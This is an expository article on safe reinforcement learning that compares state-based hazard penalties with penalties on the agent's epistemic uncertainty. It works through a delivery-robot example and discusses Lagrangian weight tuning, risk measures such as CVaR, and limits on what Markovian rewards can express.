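# Penalising risk in reinforcement learning: penalties on states and penalties on the agent's own uncertainty

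## Reward, risk and uncertainty: the two kinds of penalty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, so the designer can make the agent careful by subtracting a penalty whenever it takes a risk. There are two kinds of risk. A robot can step onto a tile that may hide a pit, or it can pick a route before it has learned enough to tell whether the route is any good. A *state penalty* applies to the first kind, and its size depends on the state the agent enters, whatever the agent knows about it. A *decision penalty* applies to the second, and its size depends on how unsure the agent is about its choice. Early in training, both penalties can apply to the same action. As the agent learns and becomes surer of its choices, the decision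 penalty shrinks, but the state penalty for entering a given state stays the same.

### The agent and its return

In the standard model, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore set out in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the environment is always in some *state*. For a robot, the state might include its position, what it is carrying and where the obstacles are. At each step, the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

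The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 they all count the same). A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

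Q(s, a) = E[G | take action a in state s, then follow π]

The usual aim in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this aim risk-neutral because it does not account for the variance of the rewards. By this standard, a policy that earns 5 every time is as good as one that earns 105 half the time and loses 95 the other half.

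Often the agent cannot see the whole state. The environment is then *partially observable*, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may leave several states possible. It can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states given all it has seen and done, and update it after every step. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, note that a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are the beliefs. The reward for an action under a belief is just an average, which *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives as

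r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability that the belief b assigns to state s.

### A robot, a parcel and a pit

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel. The short route crosses a tile that hides a pit with probability 0.2 on each delivery. Falling in subtracts 20 from the return, loses the parcel and ends the episode. The long route avoids the tile and always succeeds, but taking it subtracts 5 from the return. Before setting off, the robot can also look at the tile. Looking subtracts 1 and reveals for certain whether there is a pit, so the robot can then take the short route if there is no pit and the long route otherwise. Rewards are not discounted.

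The robot's belief at the start is 0.8 for a sound tile and 0.2 for a pit. Averaging over it gives the expected returns:

- Look first: −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 8
- Long route: 10 − 5 = 5
- Short route: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

The robot looks before it crosses, even without any penalty. Looking raises its expected return because what it sees changes what it does next. If looking did not reduce the reward, the plan would be worth 9, against 5 for the best plan without a look, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 4 in reward to look. This matters when judging any penalty, because maximising expected return already produces a good deal of sensible caution.

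The ranking of these plans depends on the probability of a pit, p, which is 0.2 in this example. The short route is worth 10 − 30p, the long route 5, and looking first 9 − 5p, so looking is the best plan for any p between 0.04 and 0.8. If the robot has no way to look, the long route is better at 0.2 but the short route is better when p is below 1/6, so a small error in the robot's estimate of p can lead it to take the wrong route.

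### Chance in the world, ignorance in the agent

That last possibility differs in kind from the pit itself. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which remains however much the agent learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent gets more. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force many times, the car will not reach exactly the same speed each time, for reasons too complex to identify. This variation is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, and weighing the car more accurately would reduce it. Both kinds can be present at once, since someone who does not know the probability of a random event has epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric quantity.

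Suppose two robots face the tile. Robot A has made thousands of deliveries and knows that a pit turns up one time in five. Robot B is new and considers it equally likely that there is never a pit or that there is one 40% of the time. Both therefore assign probability 0.2 to a pit on the next delivery and compute an expected return of 4 for the short route. Robot A has little left to learn about that route, but Robot B doesn't yet know whether it is worth 10 or −2. One pit would rule out B's first hypothesis, and ten crossings in a row without a pit would put the odds at about 165 to 1 against the second.

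*EUBRL* (2025), a work on exploration in Bayesian reinforcement learning, describes epistemic uncertainty in the same spirit, as the degree of disagreement among the models of the environment that the agent still entertains. B's two models disagree, whereas A has only one. (*EUBRL* uses "belief" for the distribution over models. A POMDP belief is a distribution over states, and the two are easy to mix up.)

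Whether there is a pit *today* fits neither category cleanly. It varies by chance between deliveries, so no amount of experience will tell the robot in advance, but during a single delivery the robot could find out by looking. Badings and colleagues count partial observability from noisy measurement as aleatoric, which is reasonable for a sensor that will never improve but less natural for an agent that can check. Penalties based on the agent's belief have to deal with this case.

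### The two formulas

A state penalty replaces the task reward r with

r(s, a, s′) − λ · h(s′)

where s′ is the state the agent enters and h(s′) is its hazard, a number the designer supplies or estimates. In the simplest version h is 1 for a dangerous state and 0 for any other. The penalty weight λ is an exchange rate: at λ = 10 the agent will give up as much as 10 units of task reward to avoid one certain entry into a dangerous state.

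The idea goes back at least to Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), who considered MDPs with "error states" and defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering one. They showed that this risk can itself take the form of a return, kept separately from the original one. To see how, give the agent 1 for entering an error state and 0 otherwise, end the episode there, and do not discount. The sum over an episode is then 1 if the agent hits an error state and 0 if it does not, and the average of that sum is the probability of hitting one. Subtracting λh at each step therefore comes to the same thing as

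expected return − λ × (probability of entering an error state)

for the episode as a whole. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses a close relative of this expression: expected return minus a penalty parameter times a discounted risk of entering forbidden states, plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random.

The robot already loses 20 when it falls into the pit. The learning algorithm can't distinguish this loss from a state penalty, because it receives only the total, but the designer intends them differently. The 20 stands for what a fall actually costs, such as the repair bill, while λh is an extra penalty meant to make the robot more careful than the costs alone would.

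A decision penalty replaces the task reward with

r(s, a) − κ · u(s, a)

where u(s, a) measures how unsure the agent is when it chooses action a in state s, and κ is the weight. There are several candidates for u, among them the disagreement between several models trained on the same task, and they do not always agree.

The best-known formula of this kind comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which writes λ for the weight. It addresses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed batch of recorded data and cannot interact further with the environment. The algorithm fits a model of the environment to the data, then trains a policy inside the model. During training, it can drift to places where the data are thin and the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. Yu and colleagues therefore penalise each action in proportion to u(s, a), an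 upper bound on the model's error there. They prove that if u is an upper bound and the weight is set to match, a policy's return in the penalised model is never more than its expected return in the real environment. In practice they have no such bound, so they estimate the error from the variance the model predicts, which can reflect noise in the environment as well as uncertainty due to limited data.

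Both formulas include the penalty in the reward, so it also affects the values of earlier actions. When the robot chooses an action at the door, far from the tile, the action values already include the expected penalty for crossing it. This is convenient, but it makes the penalty's weight hard to choose. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) illustrates the problem with a penalty of Yu and colleagues' type and data from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. At weights of 0.5 or less, the policy received high rewards inside the learned model by exploiting the model's mistakes. At 2.0 or more, it stayed in familiar situations and became overly conservative. A weight of 1.0 worked well. These values depend on the scale of the rewards and of u, so they are no guide to another task, but here a factor of four separated a weight that was too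 low from one that was too high.

### Other ways of dividing the field

"State penalty" and "decision penalty" are convenient labels, not an established taxonomy. In 2015 García and Fernández complained that safe reinforcement learning had no such taxonomy, and proposed one that separates methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores, through outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Geibel and Wysotzki's error states fall in the first group, under weighted sums of return and risk, alongside methods that define risk as the variance of the return. (Variance is a property of the whole episode, and penalising it has a different effect from applying a penalty at each step.) García and Fernández also distinguish the environment's inherent uncertainty from uncertainty about its parameters, which is close to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty,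 but they use it to subdivide worst-case methods, not to sort penalties. A 2023 mapping of the literature on risk in reinforcement learning instead uses the categories of domain risk, policy risk and exploration risk. On a natural reading of those terms, the pit would be a domain risk, a habit of always taking the short route a policy risk, and a crossing made only to find out about the tile an exploration risk.

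Some published methods mix the two kinds of penalty, and others use the same quantities without any penalty. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, trains one network to predict both the risk of a future constraint violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. If either exceeds its own threshold, a recovery action replaces the robot's planned action. *SEVI* subtracts nothing from the reward, so it is a filter rather than a penalty, but it still treats risk and uncertainty as separate reasons to intervene.

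### What learning does to each

Let h be 1 in the pit and 0 elsewhere, and let u be the standard deviation of the short route's value across the models the robot considers possible (one choice among several). The expected state penalty for taking the short route is 0.2λ for both robots A and B, because they assign the same probability to a pit. The decision penalty is 0 for A and 6κ for B.

The same thing happens to a single robot over time. Suppose it starts with no idea of the pit probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After it has seen n tiles, w of them with pits, its estimate is (w + 1)/(n + 2), the rule that Kaelbling and colleagues give for a gambling machine with unknown odds. If pits turn up at exactly their true rate, the charges for the short route develop like this:

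| Tiles seen | Pits found | Estimated pit probability | Expected state penalty | Decision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29λ | 4.8κ |
| 100 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.21λ | 1.2κ |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20λ | 0.4κ |

The expected state penalty settles at 0.2λ. An experienced robot may seldom incur the penalty because it has learned to avoid the pit, but the penalty for a fall is the same on the thousandth delivery as on the first. The decision penalty approaches zero, so in the limit the robot ranks its plans as it would with no penalty.

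This contrast holds when the hazard h is fixed and u measures epistemic uncertainty, which is how little the robot knows about the odds. If the designer estimates h from data, the state penalty will change as the estimate does. If u instead measures how unpredictable the outcome of crossing is, it will not fade, because a tile with a known 20% chance of a pit is as unpredictable on the thousandth delivery as on the first.

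A penalty on uncertainty fades only as the agent gathers data about the action in question, and the penalty itself discourages the agent from trying that action. Offline learning is the extreme case. Yu and colleagues point out that an algorithm like theirs cannot improve its model with further experience, so an action that the recorded data cover poorly keeps its penalty throughout training, much as if the designer had declared it dangerous.

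## Penalising the states the agent visits

A state penalty only works if certain states have been marked as dangerous, and often the designer marks them directly. In one of Geibel and Wysotzki's experiments, an agent controls the outflow of a tank in a chemical plant, and any state with a liquid level outside the range 0.25 to 0.75 is an error state. The designer has to know which levels are unacceptable, but not how the tank might reach them.

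The environment can also report a *cost* alongside the reward, as it does in the simulated robot tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a common benchmark. In some tasks the robot incurs a cost when it runs into hazards on its way to a goal, and in others when it moves too fast.

The agent can also learn to predict danger. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023) describes an earlier method called "intrinsic fear", which trains a model to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The method multiplies that probability by a "fear factor" and subtracts the result from the values the agent learns. A learned predictor can cover states that nobody listed, and it can work from recent observations if the agent sees only part of the state, but its predictions can be wrong.

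### How the penalty reaches earlier choices

Suppose the robot's short route has three steps: through the door, along a corridor and onto the tile. The penalty for falling into the pit arrives only on the last of these. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, passes it back to the others. After each step, the agent updates the value of the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r − λh(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

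The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and the last term is the value of the best action in the next state. In this basic version, the penalty moves back one step per delivery. The first fall lowers only the value of stepping onto the tile. On the next delivery, that lower value can reduce the value of walking along the corridor, and on the one after that, the value of going through the door. Algorithms that replay old experience spread the penalty faster.

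The update uses the best next action, so a penalty lowers the value of earlier states only if the agent has no good way to avoid the penalty from there. If the robot can turn round at the edge of the tile with little loss, walking up to the edge keeps a high value. When moves can go wrong by chance, the penalty can also lower the value of nearby states. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, a move goes in the wrong direction 21% of the time, so even standing next to an error state is risky.

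### The probability of ever failing

Recall that when failure ends the episode and there is no discounting, the expected penalty is λ times the probability of failing. To see what discounting changes, let T be the step at which the agent enters an error state. The agent pays at most once, and its discounted payment is λγᵀ, or 0 if it never fails. On average it pays

λ · [P(T = 0) + γ · P(T = 1) + γ² · P(T = 2) + …]

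At γ = 1 the discount factors disappear, and the probabilities add up to the probability of ever failing.

If the episode continues after a failure, the same sum gives λ times the expected *number* of failures, which can be greater than 1. A penalty on accumulated cost, such as one for every second spent above a speed limit, is calculated the same way.

With discounting, distant failures count for less. A certain failure 20 steps away adds as much to the expected penalty as a 12% chance of failing now at γ = 0.9, or an 82% chance at γ = 0.99. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that this discounted risk never exceeds the true risk. They interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the agent leaves the process at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as though it will probably leave before a distant failure occurs.

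A larger penalty can make up for this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent loses C at every step from then on. Suppose an unsafe action leads to the trap within H steps whatever the agent does next, and that the agent earns at most r_max per step on the way. After a safe action, it can earn at least r_min per step for ever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action always has the higher value if

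C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty C has to exceed about 1.9 if the trap is at most 10 steps away, and about 193 if it can be up to 50 steps away.

### Setting a limit on risk

Geibel and Wysotzki had two objections to simply choosing a large penalty. The designer doesn't know how much risk will remain, and if an explosion could kill people, it seems wrong to put it on the same scale as the plant's output. They ask the designer for the highest acceptable probability of failure, ω, and let the algorithm search for the weight. It maximises

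ξV − ρ

where V is the expected return and ρ the probability of entering an error state. If both use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so ξ is 1/λ.

The search starts at ξ = 0, where the agent minimises risk and ignores reward. This shows whether the agent can meet the limit at all. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, and the agent relearns after each one, until the risk from some starting state exceeds ω. In terms of λ, the algorithm starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it as far as the limit allows.

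The grid world has 36 squares, with error states along two edges and one of its two goals right beside them. Geibel and Wysotzki set the risk limit ω at 0.13. The policy with the highest value averaged a value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit everywhere. Its average value was lower, at 0.442, partly because it sent the agent to the farther goal from some squares. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which is a penalty of about 1.6, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The resulting policy lay between the other two and still met the limit, so meeting it reduced the average value only slightly.

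In the tank experiment, the controller had to keep the outflow close to a target. With a 20% chance of failure allowed, the learned controller's squared deviation from the target was 0.0076, compared with 0.0123 for an earlier, mostly analytical method. With 10% allowed, the deviations were 0.020 and 0.048. Geibel and Wysotzki call their search a heuristic because it may miss the best policy within the limit. That policy may have to choose at random between two actions, and their algorithm considers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

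### CARL: learning what a catastrophe looks like

Both experiments relied on error states that the designer had defined. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, had the agent learn to recognise them in simulation, where crashes do no harm, before it entered an environment where they matter. Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble of three to five models on many variants of a task. Each model predicts what happens next and whether it is catastrophic. In the new environment, CARL scores each plan A, a short sequence of actions, by

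R(A) − λ · g(A)

where R(A) is the predicted reward. To compute g(A), CARL takes the share of models that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up these shares over the plan. A model counts as predicting a catastrophe if it puts the probability above a threshold β, normally 0.5.

Since g adds up over steps, it is closer to an expected number of catastrophic steps than to the probability of ever failing. Plans cover only 8 to 25 steps, and a catastrophe after the plan ends adds nothing to the penalty. CARL also mixes the two kinds of penalty, because a state that only some of the models predict to be catastrophic gets a partial penalty. The size of the penalty therefore depends on both the danger and the disagreement among the models.

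Zhang and colleagues fixed λ at 10,000 times the number of models. In their driving task, reaching the goal earned a bonus of 100, so the penalty was far larger than anything the agent could gain, and in practice β determined how cautious the agent was.

The tests of CARL used environments increasingly unlike the ones in training. The driving agent had trained with cars up to 0.1 wide and had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. With a car 0.2 wide, CARL was the only method that completed the turn, while the others hit the edge in nearly every attempt. It drove more slowly, swung wider and sometimes backed up to finish the turn. In a running task with a disabled front foot, CARL scored about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for a similar planner without the penalty, and had the fewest catastrophes of any method. Its caution reduced performance in familiar conditions, where it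 did slightly worse than the alternatives at driving and at balancing a pole. With the longest poles, CARL still failed in nearly every attempt, though it lasted longer than the others.

### How large the weight must be

An agent will choose a safer plan if λ is greater than the reward it gives up divided by the reduction in failure probability. Suppose the pit turns up 10% of the time and the robot can't check for it. The short route is worth 7 and the long route 5, so the robot takes the long route only if the penalty λ for falling in exceeds 2/0.1 = 20. Rarer failures need a larger penalty. If the pit turns up 1% of the time, the difference in value between the routes grows to 4.7, and λ has to exceed 4.7/0.01 = 470.

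Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the worst case of this ratio to find a penalty that minimises the probability of failure whatever the task rewards are. For tasks without discounting in which failure ends the episode, they give its size as

(R_max − R_min) · D/C

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that is larger. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. D is the longest an episode can be expected to last, and C, the "controllability", is the smallest difference that changing the policy makes to the chance of avoiding failure. In their simplest example, each step costs 1 and the agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe state, the best policy heads straight for it, because that is the quickest way to end the episode. The penalty has to exceed 2, which is also what the formula gives. They claim that any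 smaller penalty always leaves the best policy unsafe, but when they make the same example random, a smaller one is sometimes enough. The formula is better read as a size that suffices.

Few designers know D and C, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. On a simulated navigation task in which any collision ended the episode, it failed far less often than three standard algorithms but also earned lower returns. In a grid world with lava, very large penalties slowed learning, while small ones left the policy unsafe.

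A penalty weight that works on one task does not carry over to the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments and recorded the highest weight that kept the return at or above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

### The robot and the suspect tile

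In the parcel example, the designer could attach the penalty to the pit or to the tile that may hide it. Penalising the tile is tempting, since the tile is on the map and the robot can learn to avoid it without ever falling in. The expected returns are:

| Plan | Penalty λ on the pit | Penalty λ on the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Look first | 8 | 8 − 0.8λ |
| Long route | 5 | 5 |
| Short route | 4 − 0.2λ | 4 − λ |

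Looking first is the best plan at any weight when the penalty is on the pit, because a robot that has looked never falls in. When the penalty is on the tile, a robot that looks first still incurs the penalty λ in the four cases out of five where it finds solid floor and crosses. Above λ = 3.75, looking first is worth less than 5, so the robot takes the long route without looking.

Neither plan ever ends in the pit, so the heavier penalty reduces the robot's task reward by 3 per delivery without preventing any falls. The penalty is the same for a tile the robot has just inspected as for one it has no information about, so the robot gains less from finding out which kind of tile it is facing.

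### Letting training set the weight

Designers often find it easier to say how much cost they will accept than to name a weight. The *Lagrangian method* takes a limit d on the expected cost and adjusts λ during training until the agent meets it. After each round of learning, it applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − d))

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ here as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while the agent is over the limit and can fall once it is under. At any given moment, the agent is still maximising its return minus λ times its cost, exactly as with a fixed weight.

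The penalty weight λ can swing back and forth. Suppose the limit is 0.5 crossings of the tile per delivery, η is 1 and λ starts at 3. The robot looks first and crosses on 80% of deliveries, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises to 3.3, then 3.6, then 3.9. At 3.9 the long route is better, so the robot stops crossing and λ drops to 3.4. The robot then goes back to looking first, and the cycle repeats. In the long run it averages exactly 0.5 crossings per delivery, but at any moment its policy crosses on either 80% of deliveries or none. A fixed policy with the same average would have to choose between the two plans at random.

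This robot finds its new best plan immediately after every change in λ. Real agents take time to adjust, and λ can keep rising while the policy catches up. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) calls overshoot and oscillation inherent to the learning dynamics of this update. It proposes a PID controller, borrowed from control engineering, which also responds to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation than earlier methods, though so far only in simulation.

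Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared adjusted weights with the best of 25 fixed ones on eight tasks. On PointGoal1, in which a simple robot heads for a goal among hazards, the results were:

| Weight | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
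| Best fixed weight | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Basic update | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PID update | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |

At the lower limit, the PID version had a far higher return than the others because it incurred nearly three times the permitted cost. On another task, PointPush1 with a limit of 25, it was the only one of the three to stay within the limit, and it also had the highest return. No update rule was best in every case. However, Spoor and colleagues had set the PID term for the rate of change to zero, so this is a weak test of a method designed to damp swings. The table also shows that, for the best fixed weight, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return by three quarters on PointGoal1 but by about 4% on PointCircle1, another navigation task.

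Adjusting the weight also requires tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, warns that users must still choose the initial λ and its learning rate. If these are too high, the agent may get little reward, and if they are too low, it may violate the constraint.

Even when the method reduces cost, it can make the agent too cautious. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use a "safety critic", a network that estimates the future cost of each action. On CarButton2, where a simulated car has to press buttons among hazards, an agent without constraints earned a reward of 7.51 at a cost of 10.30. With a standard safety critic under a Lagrangian constraint, the cost fell to 4.04 but the reward fell to 2.48, with large differences between runs. The paper's own version deliberately overestimates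 cost, mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It recovered the lost reward, earning 7.69, but reduced the cost less, to 6.32. Like CARL, it uses the agent's uncertainty to help judge how dangerous a state is.

### Hazards without a label

No penalty weight protects against a hazard that has h = 0. A heavier penalty on the hazards the designer did label can drive the agent towards one the designer missed. Suppose the long route includes an unlabelled staircase on which the robot falls one time in ten, losing as much as it would in the pit. The long route is now worth only 2. A robot that looks first uses the stairs only when it finds a pit, so it falls on 2% of deliveries. Once the penalty on the tile exceeds 6.75, the robot always takes the long route and falls on 10% of deliveries.

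CARL behaved similarly. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold β to 0.25, so that the models predicted catastrophes more readily, the driving agent often did not make the turn at all. Occasionally it then hit other road boundaries that it had not encountered in training.

A learned hazard predictor is least reliable in unfamiliar states. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) note in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* that neural networks tend to be overconfident on data unlike their training data, which leads trained agents to violate safety constraints. If the predictor wrongly gives an unfamiliar state a hazard of zero, the agent can enter it as freely as a state it has crossed safely many times.

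## Why a penalty at each step differs from aversion to risky returns

If a pit turns up on one delivery in ten and the robot can't check for it, the short route returns 10 nine times out of ten and −40 otherwise, including a penalty of 20 for falling in. Its average return is 5, and the long route always returns 5. An agent that maximises expected penalised reward is therefore indifferent between the two routes, although the short route's worst case is 45 lower.

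A penalty of 21 would make the robot choose the long route, but only by lowering the short route's average return. The agent would still be risk-neutral. Suppose the robot can also reach the customer by a ramp or a lift. A delivery by the ramp is always worth 5, while one by the lift is worth 10 or, if the lift breaks down, which happens half the time, 0. Neither has a pit, so both average 5 at any λ. A decision penalty based on epistemic uncertainty distinguishes between them only while the robot is still learning how often the lift breaks down.

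This happens because the expected total penalty is the sum of the expected penalties at each step, even when the steps are correlated. Suppose the robot commits to the short route for two deliveries, and a fall on the first doesn't prevent the second. In an office, each delivery has an independent 10% chance of meeting a pit. In a warehouse, the chance is also 10%, but the tile either has a pit for both deliveries or is safe for both. The robot falls 0.2 times on average in either building, so the expected state penalty is 0.2λ in both. However, the probability that it falls twice is 1% in the office and 10% in the warehouse.

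### Measuring the risk of a return

A *risk measure* turns the whole distribution of returns into one number and gives bad outcomes extra weight. A simple objective of this kind subtracts the *variance*:

E[G] − β · Var(G), where Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]

β sets how averse the agent is to risk. A return above the average adds as much to the variance as one equally far below it. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that even in simple problems, the variance of the reward still to come does not capture risk satisfactorily.

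Other measures consider only the lower end of the distribution. *Value-at-risk* at level α is a quantile, the return q that the agent fails to exceed in a fraction α of episodes. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the returns up to that point. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning (RL)*, write it as

CVaR(G) = E[G | G ≤ q]

If many episodes have the same return, the average includes only enough of them to fill the fraction α. For example, the worst 20% of short-route deliveries are the 10% that end in the pit and another 10% that succeed, so the short route's CVaR at α = 0.2 is −15. One way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α, and update the policy on those alone. The agent then learns nothing from its best episodes, which can limit exploration. CVaR also applies to other distributions,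 such as a belief over hidden states.

The *entropic risk measure* uses an exponential to give low returns more weight:

ERM(G) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βG)]

As β approaches 0, it approaches the ordinary average, and as β grows, it approaches the worst case. For the two routes, with the penalty of 20 included, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 |
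| Variance | 0 | 225 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 5 | −15 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5 | −40 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 5 | −17.6 |

### What averaging removes

If the designer replaced the short route's two outcomes with their average, the route would return 5 for certain, and any risk measure would give both routes the same value. This replacement is common in reinforcement learning, where the reward often depends on the next state but the model stores only the average reward for each state and action. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, worked out how it affects the risk in a small inventory problem.

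A shop starts with no stock, can hold up to two units and trades for two periods. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and each unit sells for 8. In each period customers want no units with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.25. Any unit left at the end is worth 1. If the shop orders two units at the start, its reward for the first period is −8, 0 or 8, depending on how many it sells, with an average of 0.

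Replacing every reward with its average in this way changes the chance of a good total, but not the best expected total or the policy that achieves it. The highest achievable probability of making more than 7.5 is 0.6875 with the true rewards and 0.25 with the averaged ones. If the shop sells both units in the first period, it has made 8 under the true rewards and can stop there. Under the averaged rewards it has made 0 and has nothing left to sell. If nobody buys in the first period, the shop is 8 down under the true rewards and has to sell both remaining units to pass 7.5. Under the averaged rewards it has lost nothing and then receives an average of 8 for the two units it still holds, so it always passes.

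The error persisted when Ma and Yu extended the comparison to 500 periods, using a normal approximation for the total. The two versions differed by about 0.2 in the probability of exceeding a total of around 1,600.

Ma and Yu call a reward "state-based" if it depends on the current state and action, and "transition-based" if it also depends on the next state. Confusingly, a state penalty λh(s′) is transition-based in their terms, because it depends on the state the agent enters. Replacing it with its average turns an occasional large penalty into a small regular one.

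They fix this by treating each transition as a state. The state "one unit in stock" becomes, for example, "had none, now has one". Since the policy fixes how much the shop ordered, this is enough to determine the reward. Every path through the original problem has a counterpart with the same probability and the same total reward, so the distribution of total reward stays the same. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) extends this to rewards that are themselves random and to policies that choose at random. In this version, a state records the old state, the action, the reward and the new state. The drawback is a much larger number of states.

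This repair keeps the risk in the model but doesn't make the agent averse to it. An agent that maximises the expected total will behave as before.

### Can a better reward do the same job?

People often prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function that flattens as the total grows, so that each extra unit adds less utility. A designer might want to rewrite the reward so that an ordinary agent, which maximises its expected return, would end up maximising such a utility.

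Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that in general this is impossible. Take two reward functions that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If their returns, G₁ and G₂, rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b positive. So the new return can only be a stretched or shifted copy of the old one, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk as it was. This rules out the usual risk-averse utilities, including the exponential one behind the entropic risk measure.

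When an agent is averse to risky returns, its best choice can depend on what it has already earned. Suppose its utility is the square root of its total earnings, and it can take either a certain 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it has earned nothing, the certain 4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.58. If it has already earned 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.24 against 10.20. The agent should therefore choose differently in the same state, whereas if the reward, including any penalty, depends only on the state and action, some policy that ignores the past is optimal.

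The exponential utility is a partial exception. Past and future rewards become separate factors in exp(−βG), so what the agent has already earned doesn't affect which action is best. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) studies this case without discounting, which the theorem doesn't cover, and finds that the best policy for the entropic measure depends only on the current state, whereas some common risk-averse objectives with discounting need a policy that depends on the history or at least on the time. For the entropic measure, discounting shrinks later rewards, which has the same effect as lowering β, so the agent becomes more willing to gamble as the episode goes on.

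A related result from Skalse and Abate applies directly to state penalties. When a task involves several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. An ordinary reward can express expected return minus λ times expected hazard, because that is a weighted sum, but except in degenerate cases it can't express "the highest return among policies that fail less than 13% of the time". Geibel and Wysotzki's search for a weight can still find a good policy that meets such a limit, but the resulting reward doesn't rank the other policies according to that limit.

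How much this matters depends on whether the designer needs the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, which is what the theorems concern. If the designer only needs one particular policy to come out best, some reward will always achieve that, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate reply that agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a fair point, although a designer may not need every pair of bad policies ranked correctly.

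Environments shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way, are also an exception. If the agent earns nothing more after reaching the end of a branch, the designer can transform the return however they like. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the new reward would not carry over to another environment. But the exception holds because everything that happened before a state in a tree can be worked out from the state itself, and a designer can give other environments the same property.

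### Putting the past into the state

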